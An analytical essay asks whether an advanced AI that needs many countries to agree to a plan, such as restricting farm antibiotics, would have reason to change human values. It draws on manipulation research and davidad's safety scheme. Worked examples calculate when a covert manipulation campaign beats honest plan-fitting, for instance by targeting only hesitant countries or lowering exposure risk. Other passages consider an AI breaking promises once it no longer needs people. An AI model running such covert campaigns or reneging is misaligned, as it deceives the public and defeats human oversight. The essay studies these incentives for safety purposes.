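# Would an advanced AI need to change human values to get its plans adopted?

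## The question and the terms it needs

Some plans that an advanced AI might produce would work only if many people, in many countries, agreed to carry them out. Researchers in AI safety, who study how to keep AI systems from causing harm, have long worried that a capable system might change what people value to reach its goals. If a plan fails whenever people reject it, an AI seems to do best by proposing things they already find acceptable. But people's values may also lead them to reject the plan, which gives an AI that can change those values a reason to do so. Which incentive is stronger depends a good deal on what "agreeing" involves and on what counts as a change of values.

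### An example: antibiotics on farms

Suppose a group of governments asks an AI to slow antibiotic resistance, in which bacteria change so that the drugs that used to kill them no longer work. The AI's best plan is for countries to restrict antibiotics on farms. Resistant bacteria travel with people, animals and food, so the plan succeeds only if about 90 of 100 countries take part.

The numbers 90 and 100 are invented, but the problem is real. Down To Earth's *79th World Health Assembly pushes for stronger global action on antimicrobial resistance* (2026) reports an estimate that resistant bacteria played some part in 4.71 million deaths in 2021. In *Stop using antibiotics to fatten livestock* (November 2026), Soubeyran, the head of the World Organisation for Animal Health, wrote that one in five of its member countries still use antibiotics to make healthy animals grow faster. So roughly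 80 countries in 100 don't use antibiotics this way. Presumably fewer would already comply with a wider restriction.

Governments have found it easier to agree to plans against antimicrobial resistance than to carry them out. At a conference in Oman in 2022, 47 countries promised to cut the antimicrobials they use in animals and agriculture by at least 30 to 50 percent by 2030, as Down To Earth reported. In 2024 the UN General Assembly added a pledge to reduce deaths from resistance by 10 percent by 2030. *Governments Asked To Recommit To Fighting Antimicrobial Resistance At Ministerial Meeting* (Fletcher, 2026) reports that two years later action lags far behind, and only about a tenth of national action plans have adequate money. *‘An unfulfilled plan helps no one’* (Global Issues, 2026) cites new World Health Organization data showing that the number of plans has doubled but few countries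 are delivering on them. *Plan adoption* therefore has to mean both that the people whose action a plan needs agree to it and that they carry it out.

A threshold of 90 is hard to reach even when most governments favour the plan. If each of the 100 countries independently adopted it with probability 0.8, the chance of reaching 90 would be under 1 percent. At 0.9 it would be about 58 percent, and at 0.95 about 99 percent. Real governments watch their neighbours and trading partners, so their decisions aren't independent, and the chance would rise less steeply than these figures suggest. Still, a fairly small shift in general willingness can decide whether the plan works, and an AI could try to produce that shift in four ways.

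An advanced AI could alter its plan instead of people's values. Soubeyran notes that some producers use antibiotics to raise profits, while others, in low- and middle-income countries, use them because they lack proper veterinary care. The government of one of these countries might refuse a bare ban on antibiotics but accept a version that supplies vets and vaccines first. This is *fitting a plan*, which means altering it until people accept it with the values they already have.

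It could offer something in exchange. Thailand built voluntary certificates for responsible antibiotic use into its farming standards and used access to export markets as the reward. A farmer who joins for the export price need not care about resistance at all. (Soubeyran reports that antibiotic use in Thai livestock more than halved between 2017 and 2019, but Thailand also brought in compulsory rules in 2018, so the certificates cannot take all the credit.)

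An advanced AI could tell people something true that they did not know. WAM's *Cumulative livestock production losses under high-AMR case could reach $318 billion* (2026) summarises a report by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization on the trade-off in using antibiotics to promote livestock growth. The drugs bring clear short-term gains, but livestock losses reach about $318 billion by 2040 in the scenario with high resistance, against about $53 billion in the most severe scenario for phasing them out. A minister who cares only about farm income might change course on learning this, without any change in values.

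The AI could instead change the standards by which people judge the plan. Farmers might come to believe that dosing healthy animals is wrong however profitable it is, and voters to give a stranger's infection in 2050 the same weight as a neighbour's income today. This is *value change*, a lasting change in someone's values, whatever caused it.

### Belief, preference and values

The four routes differ in what they change: the plan, the rewards, people's beliefs, or their values. With actual people, a change in beliefs can be hard to tell from a change in values, and much of the disagreement about AI influence is about such cases.

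A *belief* is something a person takes to be true, such as that resistance is rising or that a ban would reduce the herd's growth by a tenth. A *preference* is what a person would choose from several options, such as beef over lentils, or the ban over no ban. *Values* are the lasting standards a person uses to judge many different situations. Preferences are the most superficial of the three. They shift whenever beliefs, prices or moods do, so a new preference for the ban doesn't by itself show that anything deeper has changed.

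Psychologists distinguish preferences from values in a similar way. Rozin, Markwith and Stoess (1997), in *Moralization and Becoming a Vegetarian*, describe values as more durable than preferences and more central to a person's sense of self. Parents pass values on more readily, and laws and institutions support them. People don't need to justify liking eggplant or disliking olives, but they tend to accumulate reasons for a moral position. Rozin and his colleagues use the term *moralization* for the change from preference to value, in which something morally neutral takes on moral weight. Their clearest example at the time was cigarette smoking in the United States.

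Rozin and colleagues tested part of this on about a hundred people who avoided meat, using questionnaires from 1987. They compared 36 people who had started for moral or ecological reasons with 26 who had started for their health. The moral group rejected a wider range of animal foods (23.8 against 19.9 on a scale up to 27), gave more reasons for doing so, and found meat more disgusting. They liked the taste of meat about as much as the health group did, which the researchers had not expected. The survey was small, drew on volunteers around one university, and questioned each person only once. It supports the idea that a moral stance spreads to related cases, but it does not test whether such a stance lasts longer, which is the part of the definition that matters most when the worry is about permanent change.

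When someone learns how farms keep animals and stops eating meat, their beliefs and food preferences have changed, but it is hard to say whether their values have too.

One answer is no, because the person always thought it wrong to cause needless suffering but had never connected that principle with eating meat. *Understanding the Process of Moralization* (Feinberg, Kovacheff and colleagues, 2019) calls this kind of link between new information and a principle someone already holds *moral piggybacking*, a term taken from Rozin. This plausibly describes many people. *The Meat Paradox, Omnivore’s Akrasia, and Animal Ethics* discusses how people can value the lives and wellbeing of animals while eating them, partly by keeping the thought of the animal apart from the thought of the meat. For someone like that, a visit to a farm connects eating meat with a value they already held.

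Other people describe something that sounds more like a new standard. In *Constructing Moral Selves Through Food*, an interview study in the UK, a participant called Laura recalls how seeing slaughterhouse practices changed her thinking and concludes that "Animals are actually equal to us". That claim is about the standing of all animals, so it applies to zoos, leather and medical research as well as food. Laura was looking back, though, and people simplify their accounts of how they changed their minds.

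One useful test is to imagine the facts changing back, so that the new vegetarian is offered meat from a farm that keeps its animals very well. If the person eats it, they were applying their old standard all along and only a belief had changed. If they still refuse years later and have started to judge other practices by the same rule, a value has changed. Some results will be mixed. Someone may have always cared about both animals and family tradition, and the footage may have permanently changed how much weight they give each. That is best counted as a modest value change.

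The test can also give different answers at different times. Feinberg and colleagues followed people through a university course on the suffering behind meat production and through two short video courses of their own design. They found evidence in their models for two main routes to moralization: moral emotions, such as guilt and disgust, and piggybacking. They treat moralization as a matter of degree, in which each new reminder can push a person further along or provoke a reaction in the opposite direction. So a person may start with a corrected belief and an old principle, and months later hold a standard that no longer depends on the belief.

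So an AI that restricts itself to true information may still change people's values, because some true information has that effect on some people. In the antibiotic plan, a table of projected losses probably won't change a minister's values, but film from inside a crowded pig shed might.

People's behaviour doesn't settle the matter either. *Why Are General Moral Values Poor Predictors of Concrete Moral Behavior* compares people's moral values with what they eat. General moral concern for others had no significant relation to how often people ate chicken. Even concern specifically about animal welfare was only very weakly related, with a standardised coefficient of −0.07, where 0 means no relation. Its link with eating meat substitutes was stronger, at 0.23. People can hold a value for decades without acting on it, or act as though they held it when their real reason is price. A count of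 90 countries that restrict antibiotics would therefore be very little evidence of whether anyone's values had changed.

### Persuasion and manipulation

*Persuasion* is changing what someone believes or wants by communicating with them, whether fairly or not. *Manipulation* is influence that bypasses a person's own judgement, often covertly. The two overlap in a misleading speech, for example, but a form with a cleverly chosen default option may manipulate people while communicating little.

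Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, use "persuasion" more narrowly. For them, a person who knows about an attempt at influence is being persuaded if they assent to it and coerced if they don't. Manipulation requires the person to be at least partly unaware of the attempt. They set out four axes along which definitions of manipulation differ rather than offering a single definition, because they think none commands agreement.

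The first term is *incentives*. Informally, a system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises the reward it receives in training. Carroll and colleagues define this more strictly with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from a system's decisions, through features of the world, to the quantity the system is trained to increase. The system has an incentive to control a feature if a path runs from decision to reward through that feature. In the antibiotic example, one such path runs from the AI's message to a minister's values, then to the country's vote, and then to the plan's success. This is an *instrumental incentive*, a reason to bring something about because it helps to reach a further goal. The system may still not use the path, because training may never have found it or an easier path may exist.

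*Intent* distinguishes patterns of influence from accidents. A system intends an influence if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how that influence affects its objective. One proposal that Carroll and colleagues review has three conditions: the system performed the action, it had alternatives, and no alternative had better expected results under its own model of the world. A system can have intent in this sense without being conscious, but judging whether it does requires some access to its model of the world, which is hard to get for a language model.

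*Covertness* is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. Carroll and colleagues think it is probably a prerequisite for manipulation, since people cannot consent to or resist what they do not notice. They admit it is unclear what people must be unaware of. Almost nobody understands in detail how a recommendation algorithm works, but that alone can hardly make every recommendation manipulative.

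The last axis is *harm*, and it is the most contentious. Under one definition, an action harms a person if they would have been better off, on balance, without it. This comparison is difficult because people change all the time without any AI, often for the better, and deciding which changes count as damage is itself a value judgement.

An example from the same paper shows that a system can be high on some axes and low on others. A system chooses the order of maths exercises for a student, and its training rewards it when the student learns. This gives it an incentive to change the student's beliefs, which is deliberate, since the system would be useless without it. If it plans the sequence around the effect on the student, there is also intent. But covertness is low, because the student knows that the exercises are meant to teach and may well have asked for them, and there is no harm, because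 the student gets better at maths. A definition of manipulation that covered all intentional influence would therefore include ordinary teaching.

A harder case arises if the AI promoting the antibiotic plan studies each minister and sends each one a different selection of true stories, perhaps about a dead child to one and a ruined exporter to another. Carroll and colleagues give a similar example, in which someone keeps a friend off a plane by describing real crashes. The AI has the incentive and the intent, and the ministers do not know why they received those stories. Harm is doubtful, because fewer people die if the plan works. It still seems right to call this manipulation, since the AI chose the stories to get past the ministers' judgement about how typical they are. Anyone who makes harm a necessary condition has to disagree, and will then find it hard to object to an AI that manipulates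 people for their own good.

The loss figures above could have a similar effect. Quoting $318 billion against $53 billion suggests that a phase-out would save the difference. It would do so only if it prevented the high-resistance scenario, which also depends on how hospitals and pharmacies use the drugs. An honest AI would have to add this, even though it would then persuade fewer countries.

Offers also need to be distinguished from coercion, which a definition cited by Carroll and colleagues describes as reducing a person's acceptable choices to one. Better access to export markets gives the farmer another option, but a threat to close every market to a country that refuses leaves its government with only one acceptable choice. A government that signs under that threat has not meaningfully agreed.

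### Why an AI might need agreement

An AI is *dependent on agreement* when its plan fails unless enough people consent and act. This dependence can have four sources, some of which disappear more easily than others.

Developers might restrict an AI to giving advice. The AI can then only write text, so its suggestions take effect only if a person acts on them. Developers can reverse this design decision by connecting the system to software that can take actions.

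An advanced AI may lack the physical means to carry out its plans. Even with free use of the internet, it cannot itself inspect a feed mill or vaccinate a sow. With money, it could hire people to do some of this work, and they would not need to share the plan's aims. Better robots would reduce this limitation further.

The law may require an AI to get consent. Each state makes the rules for its own farms, so an AI that found a way to cut off the supply of antibiotics would still have no right to do it. This dependence on consent constrains only an AI that obeys the law.

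Finally, the task may be collective, in that the result consists of what many people do. For example, nobody can restrict antibiotics on farms while millions of farmers carry on using them. Extra intelligence does not change this, though force might, since farmers can also change their feed out of fear. Force cannot produce some other collective results, such as a fair vote, which requires free consent.

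The antibiotic plan needs people's consent for all four reasons, and the last would remain even if an AI had robots, money and legal authority. The plan is therefore a favourable case for the view that an AI must work with the values people already have. A plan that needs consent only because the AI cannot yet do the physical work itself would support that view much less.

It also matters whose consent the plan needs. When Thailand placed its feed mills under veterinary supervision, the government decided and the mills had to comply. "Ninety countries" might mean the publics of ninety countries, or it might mean ninety cabinets and the few hundred officials who advise them, a far smaller group to influence. Because the plan can survive ten refusals, the AI has little to gain from pressing the most willing governments or the most stubborn, so the pressure falls on the ones in between.

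### The origin of the question and its two parts

On 9 May 2012, a contributor to an online forum about rationality and AI posed a close version of this question. The contributor described an AI that aims to maximise human well-being, as each person understands it, and that can judge this about as well as the most perceptive human. The AI cannot rewire brains and can influence people's values only by means that humans already have, such as argument or deception. The contributor asked whether this restriction would be enough to make the AI safe. People who replied disagreed about how much persuasion alone can achieve.

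That thought experiment limits the AI's tools, while dependence on agreement limits which plans can succeed and leaves the AI just as persuasive.

One question is whether needing many people's agreement gives an AI more or less reason to persuade them or change what they value. Answering it requires comparing the four routes to agreement, because an AI that needs consent has an incentive to use whichever route is easiest and most reliable.

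The other question is whether carrying out a plan changes people's values even when nobody has been persuaded of anything, and if so, whether they could accept that change. Suppose the AI fits its plan perfectly to existing values and misleads nobody, and 90 countries restrict antibiotics on their farms. Twenty years later, a generation of farmers has grown up under the rules, and many of them may regard the old practice as shameful, as Americans came to regard smoking.

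## The argument that needing wide agreement lowers the incentive to change values

An AI that needs 90 governments to restrict antibiotics on farms has a lot to lose if one of them catches it tampering with people's values. So needing wide agreement might make changing values less attractive to an AI.

The comments under *A list of core AI safety problems* (davidad, 2023) include an explicit statement of this idea. The post summarises a scheme that davidad, an AI safety researcher, called the Open Agency Architecture and later Safeguarded AI. Developers would keep a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, sealed inside a secure computer. They would use it only to produce plans for limited tasks over limited periods, each with a proof that the plan meets a written specification. Countries would have to negotiate and agree on the objectives.

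One reader asked how the scheme would rule out plans that work partly through propaganda, since any large plan has countless side effects on people. Another replied that the scheme already requires global agreement to follow the AI's plans, so "maybe propagandizing people is not necessary". The second reader added that machines might by then do most of the work in the economy and in science, so the plans would not need motivated people.

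These two reasons don't fit together well. Only the need for agreement supports the idea that dependence protects people's values, because it means the AI has to take account of what they value. If machines do the work, the AI has less reason to persuade people, but also less reason to care whether they object.

The comment also doesn't explain why the AI would adapt its plan to countries' existing values rather than change those values. In davidad's scheme, people settle the objectives before the AI searches for a plan, so the AI doesn't have to win their agreement afterwards. In the antibiotic example, the AI already has a plan and must still get countries to accept it. The fuller version below is therefore a reconstruction.

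### The argument in four premises

1. The plan works only if many parties, each deciding for itself, agree to it and carry it out.
2. Fitting the plan to the values these parties already have usually costs less than changing those values.
3. A campaign to change values may come to light or meet resistance, and this becomes more likely as the number of parties grows.
4. If the campaign comes to light anywhere, the plan fails everywhere.

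An AI trying to get its plan adopted will therefore usually do better by fitting the plan to people's existing values than by changing those values, and this advantage grows with the number of parties that must agree.

The argument applies even if the AI isn't well-meaning. A system that aimed only to reduce resistant infections and gave no weight to farmers' wishes would still have a reason to leave their values alone. This is much of the argument's appeal, because developers can't yet reliably check what a system is aiming at. But the conclusion is only about incentives, and a system may misjudge what would serve its aims.

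Premises 3 and 4 mainly cover influence that people would object to if they knew about it. A health ministry that puts up posters against smoking can't be exposed, because its campaign is already public. People may still resist an open campaign, especially one run by an AI, but the risk is smaller than with hidden influence. The argument therefore gives an AI a good reason to avoid manipulation but a much weaker reason to avoid changing values openly.

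Two features of davidad's scheme would strengthen the case for fitting plans to people's existing values. The AI's score ignores everything that happens after a deadline, so a change in values that takes thirty years would not help a plan that ends in five. The score also stops rising once the plan's probability of success reaches a cap, such as 98 percent. An AI whose fitted plan had already reached that level would gain nothing by trying to change the remaining doubters' values. If the fitted plan had only a 70 percent chance, the cap would make no difference.

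### An AI that counts outrage as a loss

The forum contributor who posed a version of the question in 2012 gave a different reason for an AI to leave human values alone. The contributor imagined an AI that tries to raise people's well-being, and argued that tampering with their values would outrage them and so lower it. The contributor added that angry people might shut the AI down, which is closer to the argument from dependence.

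This version needs a much better AI, one that understands and pursues human well-being. One critic complained that the contributor's assumption of such an AI contained the whole difficulty of building a safe system. The argument from the four premises doesn't need this assumption, but it applies only to a plan that fails without consent.

The contributor's version also counts outrage only when it occurs, and a change that nobody notices causes none. Even when people notice, an AI that adds up well-being over a century might accept ten years of anger in return for ninety years of contentment. A participant in the discussion made a related point about Japan, whose people became rather fond of the United States after losing a war to it.

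Most of the critics argued from history, and their examples hit different premises.

Some contributors pointed to religion. One wrote that religious leaders have shown an almost unlimited power to change what people value, and that an AI could start a religion or take over an existing one. This challenges premise 2, that fitting a plan to people's values is easier than changing them. Converts are often grateful, so there may be no scandal to uncover. But the great religions took centuries to spread, and none has a majority in as many as nine out of ten countries. The same contributor noted that they also met a lot of defiance. Religion is good evidence that people's values can change deeply on a very large scale, but it gives little reason to think that changing them would be easier than adding vets and vaccines to a treaty on antibiotics.

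Others cited Nazism as proof that ordinary people can come to accept monstrous values. The contributor replied that the rest of the world had fought it. The critics answered that the Allies won because they were stronger, and that most countries would probably have stood by if Germany had persecuted its own minorities without starting a war. This objection weakens premise 3, because resistance to a change in values may come late or not at all. It is less effective against a plan that needs 90 countries to agree voluntarily, because the Nazis won over much of one country but used armies against its neighbours.

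One critic used Lenin as an example to argue that an AI could misjudge people and begin a campaign that damages its own plan. Lenin presumably did not want peasants to destroy their farms in protest, but his policies led them to do so. Even if all four premises are true, they protect people only from an AI that forecasts their reactions fairly well.

Diamonds are a harder case for the argument. The mining company De Beers persuaded millions of people to want them, and a critic in the discussion thought the consumer market would hardly exist otherwise. The company advertised openly, and people did not revolt. By the definitions used here, De Beers mostly changed a preference, and perhaps a custom about how to show love, but not people's broader standards. Yet a new preference may be enough to get a plan adopted. The example suggests that an AI that needed agreement could often get it by changing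 what people want rather than their values, at little risk.

Slow moral change is the hardest case for premise 3. A participant cited Steven Pinker's *The Better Angels of Our Nature* on attitudes to violence. People in the Middle Ages set cats on fire for entertainment, and going to war for territory, once normal, seemed almost unthinkable in 2012. The participant thought such changes last because they help complex societies to function, so an AI could not push people towards ruinous values. The reply was that a complex society could function perfectly well with infanticide or the gender roles of the 1950s. When a change takes generations, there is no particular day on which someone could expose it, and the people most likely to object die before it is complete. The protection is mostly the time this takes, which rules out the method for an AI whose plan has to work by 2030 but not for one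 with no deadline.

None of these examples tests premise 4, that exposure in one place ruins the plan everywhere. Simple arithmetic shows that the argument depends heavily on this premise.

### A worked comparison

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the full benefit of the antibiotic plan is worth 1 and failure is worth 0.

Fitting the plan to people's existing values requires concessions, such as a longer transition for poor countries. Suppose the fitted version keeps 80 percent of the benefit and has a 70 percent chance of adoption. Its expected value is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 of the full benefit.

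A covert campaign to change values keeps the full benefit, because the AI doesn't have to compromise. Suppose the campaign always works unless someone exposes it, each country has an independent 1 percent chance of exposure, and a single exposure makes the plan fail. With *n* countries, the campaign's expected value is 0.99ⁿ of the full benefit.

| Countries in the campaign | Value of the campaign | Value of the fitted plan |
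|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.56 |
| 30 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| 58 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 90 | 0.40 | 0.56 |

The campaign is far better than the alternative with five countries, about equal to it with 58, and clearly worse with 90. On these assumptions, needing wide agreement does lower the incentive to change values.

The result would reverse if the AI were slightly better at hiding its influence. With 90 countries, the campaign becomes the better choice once the chance of exposure in each falls below about 0.64 percent. Nothing in the argument suggests that more capable systems would be worse at hiding their influence.

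Whether the risks of exposure in different countries are independent matters even more. Suppose the AI runs one campaign everywhere, with the same model and methods, and has a single 10 percent chance of exposure. The campaign is then worth 0.90 however many countries take part, which is much more than the fitted plan is worth. The fitted plan is worth more only if the chance of exposure is above 44 percent.

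In a real campaign, the chances of discovery in different countries would probably be partly independent. Each of the ninety countries has its own newspapers, opposition parties and intelligence services. But an AI that wrote all the messages would leave similar traces everywhere, so investigators in different countries would tend to succeed or fail together. Adding countries would therefore raise the risk by less than the table suggests.

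The example also assumes that an exposure does far more damage than a refusal. If a country refuses the fitted plan, the AI loses only that country, and the plan can still succeed with up to ten refusals. If each of 100 countries independently accepted the fitted version with a probability of about 0.91, the chance of reaching 90 would be roughly 70 percent, as assumed. But the AI loses all 100 countries if any one of them exposes the campaign. If exposure lost only the country where it happened, the campaign would lose about one country in 100 on average and would almost certainly succeed.

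If the AI were caught manipulating people in one country, distrust would probably spread to others when the plan relied on trust in the AI's advice, since every government would wonder what the AI had told its own voters. But a government whose farmers had already switched to vaccines and were doing well might keep the restrictions even after learning that the AI had manipulated people elsewhere. Premise 4 therefore looks weakest for plans that clearly benefit those who carry them out.

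However, the example treats exposure as no worse than an ordinary failure. Governments that caught an AI manipulating their citizens might switch it off or reject everything it proposed afterwards. Suppose the AI counts this as an extra loss. Even with a single 10 percent risk of exposure, the campaign is worth no more than the fitted plan once that loss reaches 3.4 times the full benefit. An AI that expected to propose dozens of plans over many years could lose that much. The need for agreement on later plans may therefore restrain an AI more than the need for agreement on this one.

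### How many people have to consent

The example treats each country as one party, but a few leaders may decide for millions of people. If the plan needed agreement only from the heads of government of five large meat exporters, the campaign would score 0.95 and the argument would fail.

However, premise 3 depends on how many separate chances there are for someone to notice, more than on the number of leaders. A minister has advisers who read the same briefings, rivals who would welcome a scandal and journalists who ask where a new opinion came from, so a campaign aimed at one person may have to avoid detection by twenty. But a private conversation between a minister and a chatbot may have no witnesses.

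Signing an agreement also takes fewer people than carrying it out. An AI might manipulate 90 ministers into signing while farmers kept medicating healthy pigs. To stop them, it would still have to make the plan worthwhile for the farmers, persuade them too, or rely on governments to force them. The argument is stronger for plans that need willing action from many people than for plans that need only a treaty.

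In future, an AI's plans may need the agreement of fewer people. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, from 80,000 Hours, summarises an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, whose *AI 2027* is a scenario of very fast AI progress. He expects almost all jobs to be at risk, and people's political power with them, because governments have less reason to care about citizens whose work they don't need. He also warns that one to three companies could take over the work and choose their AI systems' values in private. This forecast may be wrong, but if it came true, "wide agreement" might mean the agreement of a few executives and officials. An AI would then have more incentive to influence them, because there would be so few.

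Needing agreement from too many parties can also be a problem, because it gets harder to fit a plan to everyone's values as their number grows. In the discussion of *A list of core AI safety problems*, davidad suggested considering only plans that leave everyone at least as well off as they would be without a superintelligence. A commenter replied with two imaginary fanatics, Gregg and Jeff. Both believe that heretics must suffer, but they disagree about who the heretics are, and everyone is a heretic to at least one of them. Any plan that improves anyone's life therefore makes the world worse by Gregg's or Jeff's standards. If both have a veto, no improvement is acceptable to everyone, even if they are only two people among billions.

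The objection defeats premise 2 when a plan needs unanimous consent, because no version of the plan then fits everyone's existing values. An AI that insisted on success would have to change the fanatics' minds or get around them. Requiring only 90 of 100 countries to agree avoids the problem unless fanatics like Gregg and Jeff run more than ten of them. Unanimity is hard to reach even when the possible objectors are less extreme. For 90 countries to accept a plan unanimously with a probability of 70 percent, each would have to accept it with a probability of about 99.6 percent. An AI therefore has much less reason to work on people's values if its plan can go ahead despite some refusals.

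### Doing both at once

An AI could fit its plan to the values people already hold in most countries, and campaign to change values only in the countries that still hesitate.

Suppose 80 countries are certain to accept the fitted version, and the AI needs ten more. It runs a covert campaign in ten hesitant countries, with the same 1 percent chance of exposure in each and the same disaster if anyone finds out. The campaign has about a 0.90 probability of staying hidden, and the fitted plan keeps 80 percent of the benefit, so combining the two approaches is worth about 0.72. Fitting alone is worth 0.56, and a campaign in all 90 countries is worth 0.40. The combination remains better than fitting alone as long as the AI targets no more than 35 countries.

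The argument has a serious weakness, because its premises compare two pure strategies and a capable planner would rarely restrict itself to either. The premises give an AI a reason not to try to change everyone's values, but it could still manipulate the people whose decisions are in doubt. Anyone watching for such manipulation should look closely at the countries that changed their minds late, since those that agreed at once would provide little evidence of it.

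If the manipulation were exposed in one hesitant country, the AI could also lose the 80 that had agreed honestly, a risk that a small campaign on its own would not carry. The better the fitted plan is doing, the more the AI risks by adding manipulation to it, and the less it stands to gain. If 89 countries had agreed and several others were close to agreeing without any pressure, waiting would probably be the safer choice.

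### How long dependence lasts

Everything so far assumes that the AI needs people. For physical work, this may stop being true, and forecasters disagree widely about when.

In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, proposed a demanding milestone, a population of AI systems that could maintain itself and keep growing if every human died. The systems would have to run mines, power stations, chip factories and the robots that repair them. In the debate *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra said this was more likely than not within ten years, while the journalist Timothy B. Lee gave it less than a 10 percent chance within twenty. Lee's median estimate was fifty years, with a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens.

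Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about what holds robots back. Cotra suspects that AI limits them more than hardware does, in which case better AI would make existing machines much more useful. Lee points to hands that lack a human sense of touch, and to parts that wear out. He once visited a company whose delivery robots worked well and seemed about to be everywhere. Six years later the company had grown a great deal, but its robots were still not everywhere. He also doubts that AI systems would have all the unwritten knowledge of chip factory workers. Cotra replied that companies will train AI to do exactly that work because automating it is profitable.

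Developments since then have given each of them some support. *It's Crunch Time* (2026), from the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, noted that by March Cotra said she had underestimated AI again, because predictions she had made in January were already starting to come true. Robot production is also rising quickly. *New Labor Clocks In*, from City News Service, forecasts that Chinese shipments of humanoid robots will grow from about 18,000 in 2025 to 62,500 in 2026. At that rate, shipments would pass 100 million a year in about six years. If they doubled each year instead, it would take between ten and eleven. Growth this fast rarely lasts, and the gap between Cotra's forecast and Lee's depends partly on how soon it slows.

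The robots' abilities are less impressive than their numbers. *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026) reports that most of them are still in laboratories and showrooms. City News Service describes a Chinese factory where robots load parts with a success rate above 98 percent but take 35 to 40 seconds per part, while a skilled worker takes about 15. The same article says humanoids are at least eight years away from doing skilled jobs in car production, such as welding and painting. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the company Figure's robots completed 56 percent of trials of chores such as folding towels in unfamiliar homes. A version trained without Figure's data on human behaviour completed 9 percent. That is rapid progress, but a machine that fails almost half the time is too unreliable to look after a sick calf.

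Companies plan to automate much more. The logistics firm GXO aims to put up to 1,000 humanoid robots in its warehouses over four years if trials go well (Robotics & Automation News, *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots*, 2026). Samsung intends to automate its factories fully or almost fully by 2030, with AI agents supervising the machines (Vedomosti, *Андроиды выходят на смену*, 2026, citing Bloomberg). The same article describes most of the humanoids now working in industry as test projects. An AI that needs physical work done across 90 countries will therefore probably depend on human workers for some years yet, though perhaps not for decades.

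An AI could still need people's labor after it no longer needs their agreement, because the workers it directs need not know its plan. Cotra asked Lee about an AI directing unskilled workers who wear cameras and earpieces. Lee thought this might be possible a decade or more before robots could do everything, but that it would take tens of millions of people, since someone has to be present at each mine and each broken cable. He also hoped that people would not put up with it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, has imagined a rogue AI paying people to wear sensor gloves so that they could do tasks for it and supply training data.

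The antibiotic plan would still need consent for longer than most plans, because it works by changing what farmers do. But if machines fed and treated most of the world's livestock, then besides governments, the plan would depend on a few thousand owners and software suppliers instead of millions of farmers.

An AI's incentives would also change before it stopped needing people. Much of the case against a covert campaign was that exposure would ruin the AI's later plans. An AI that expected to need people for only three more years would have far fewer such plans to protect than one that expected to need them for fifty, so a risky campaign would look better to it. It would also have less use for slow moral change, which might not finish in time.

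An AI might also break agreements it has already made. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that people sometimes keep promises at their own expense because of emotions that were useful to their ancestors. It doubts that training would happen to give an AI the same emotions. If that is right, an AI might fit its plan to what farmers value while it needs them, then drop the vets and vaccines once it doesn't. Governments that accept such a plan would be wise to get the parts they care about early, while they can still refuse to continue.

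## Winning agreement by fitting plans to existing values

To fit a plan to people's values, an AI has to learn what each party wants and then find a version of the plan that enough of them will accept. It could bargain with them, mediate between them or trade with them. Mediation has the best experimental evidence, but that evidence also gives a reason for caution, because some participants changed their positions even though nobody had trained the AI to change them.

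### How davidad's scheme would bargain

*An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (davidad, 2022) describes a sequence of AI services with human decisions in between. In this architecture, a sealed superintelligence only produces plans, and the process includes a bargaining stage.

1. An agenda-setting system helps the stakeholders' representatives agree on which principles and outcomes are open to negotiation.
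2. AI "modellers" build a mathematical model of the relevant parts of the world, and people review it much as programmers review code. The model describes the world and contains no goals.
3. AI "elicitors" help stakeholders express what they want in the model's formal language. Some elicitors look for mistakes by describing futures that satisfy every stated wish but that people would still hate.
4. A learning system searches for policies, or rules for choosing actions, that do well under different weightings of those wishes. A simulator looks for ways each policy could go wrong.
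5. A bargaining solver calculates what each policy is worth to each stakeholder and selects one that is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other option would make someone better off without making someone else worse off.
6. Stakeholders receive reports on the selected policy and on what would happen without it. They then decide whether to deploy it, for example by a weighted majority vote.

People's wishes are recorded at step 3, before the search begins, so the system that searches for policies can't improve its score by changing what Thailand wants. The final vote is less well protected, because a slanted report could win approval for a policy that would have been rejected after an honest one. The process is also meant to run again after a fixed period. A commenter on *A list of core AI safety problems* thought that some side effects on people's values were inevitable and would shape what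 people asked for in the next round.

davidad has a separate defence against plans that work through propaganda. The score penalises a plan for moving the world away from the course it would take if no powerful AI acted. On its own, this could lead an AI to control people so that they stayed on that course. The AI's model therefore has to be deeply uncertain about human behaviour, so that leaving people alone becomes the safest way to avoid the penalty. A reply in the same discussion conceded that someone could remove this uncertainty and add a detailed model of how human nervous systems respond to language. The resulting policy would then probably try to argue people into things.

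This defence would be hard to use with the antibiotic plan, which works only if farmers change what they do. An AI deliberately kept uncertain about human behaviour could hardly judge whether 90 countries would comply.

The scheme also doesn't prevent the stakeholders from choosing persuasion themselves. Kolly and Segerie write in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, which davidad proofread, that the agenda-setting system would help stakeholders choose a "pivotal process", a large intervention meant to end the period of greatest danger from AI. Their two examples are nanobots everywhere and "a very persuasive chatbot". If ninety governments chose the chatbot, the AI's plan would fit those governments' values, but the AI could then start changing everyone else's. Kolly and Segerie also ask who the stakeholders would be, and mention countries, religions, companies and future generations. The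 risk seems greatest if only governments count as stakeholders.

### A bargain between two countries

Suppose two countries are bargaining over antibiotic use on farms. Country A is rich and has plenty of vets, while country B is poorer and has few. Each country scores three plans by how much better each plan is for it than no agreement, which counts as 0. The scores are invented.

| Plan | Gain to A | Gain to B | Sum | Product |
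|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ban | 11 | 1 | 12 | 11 |
| Slow phase-out, with vets and vaccines first | 7 | 4 | 11 | 28 |
| Voluntary certificates | 2 | 6 | 8 | 12 |

davidad's list proposes a rule named after the mathematician John Nash, which multiplies the parties' gains and picks the plan with the largest product. Here that is the phase-out. Adding the gains would favour the ban, which gives A nearly everything. Multiplication works against such plans because a gain close to zero drags down the product, however much the other side gets.

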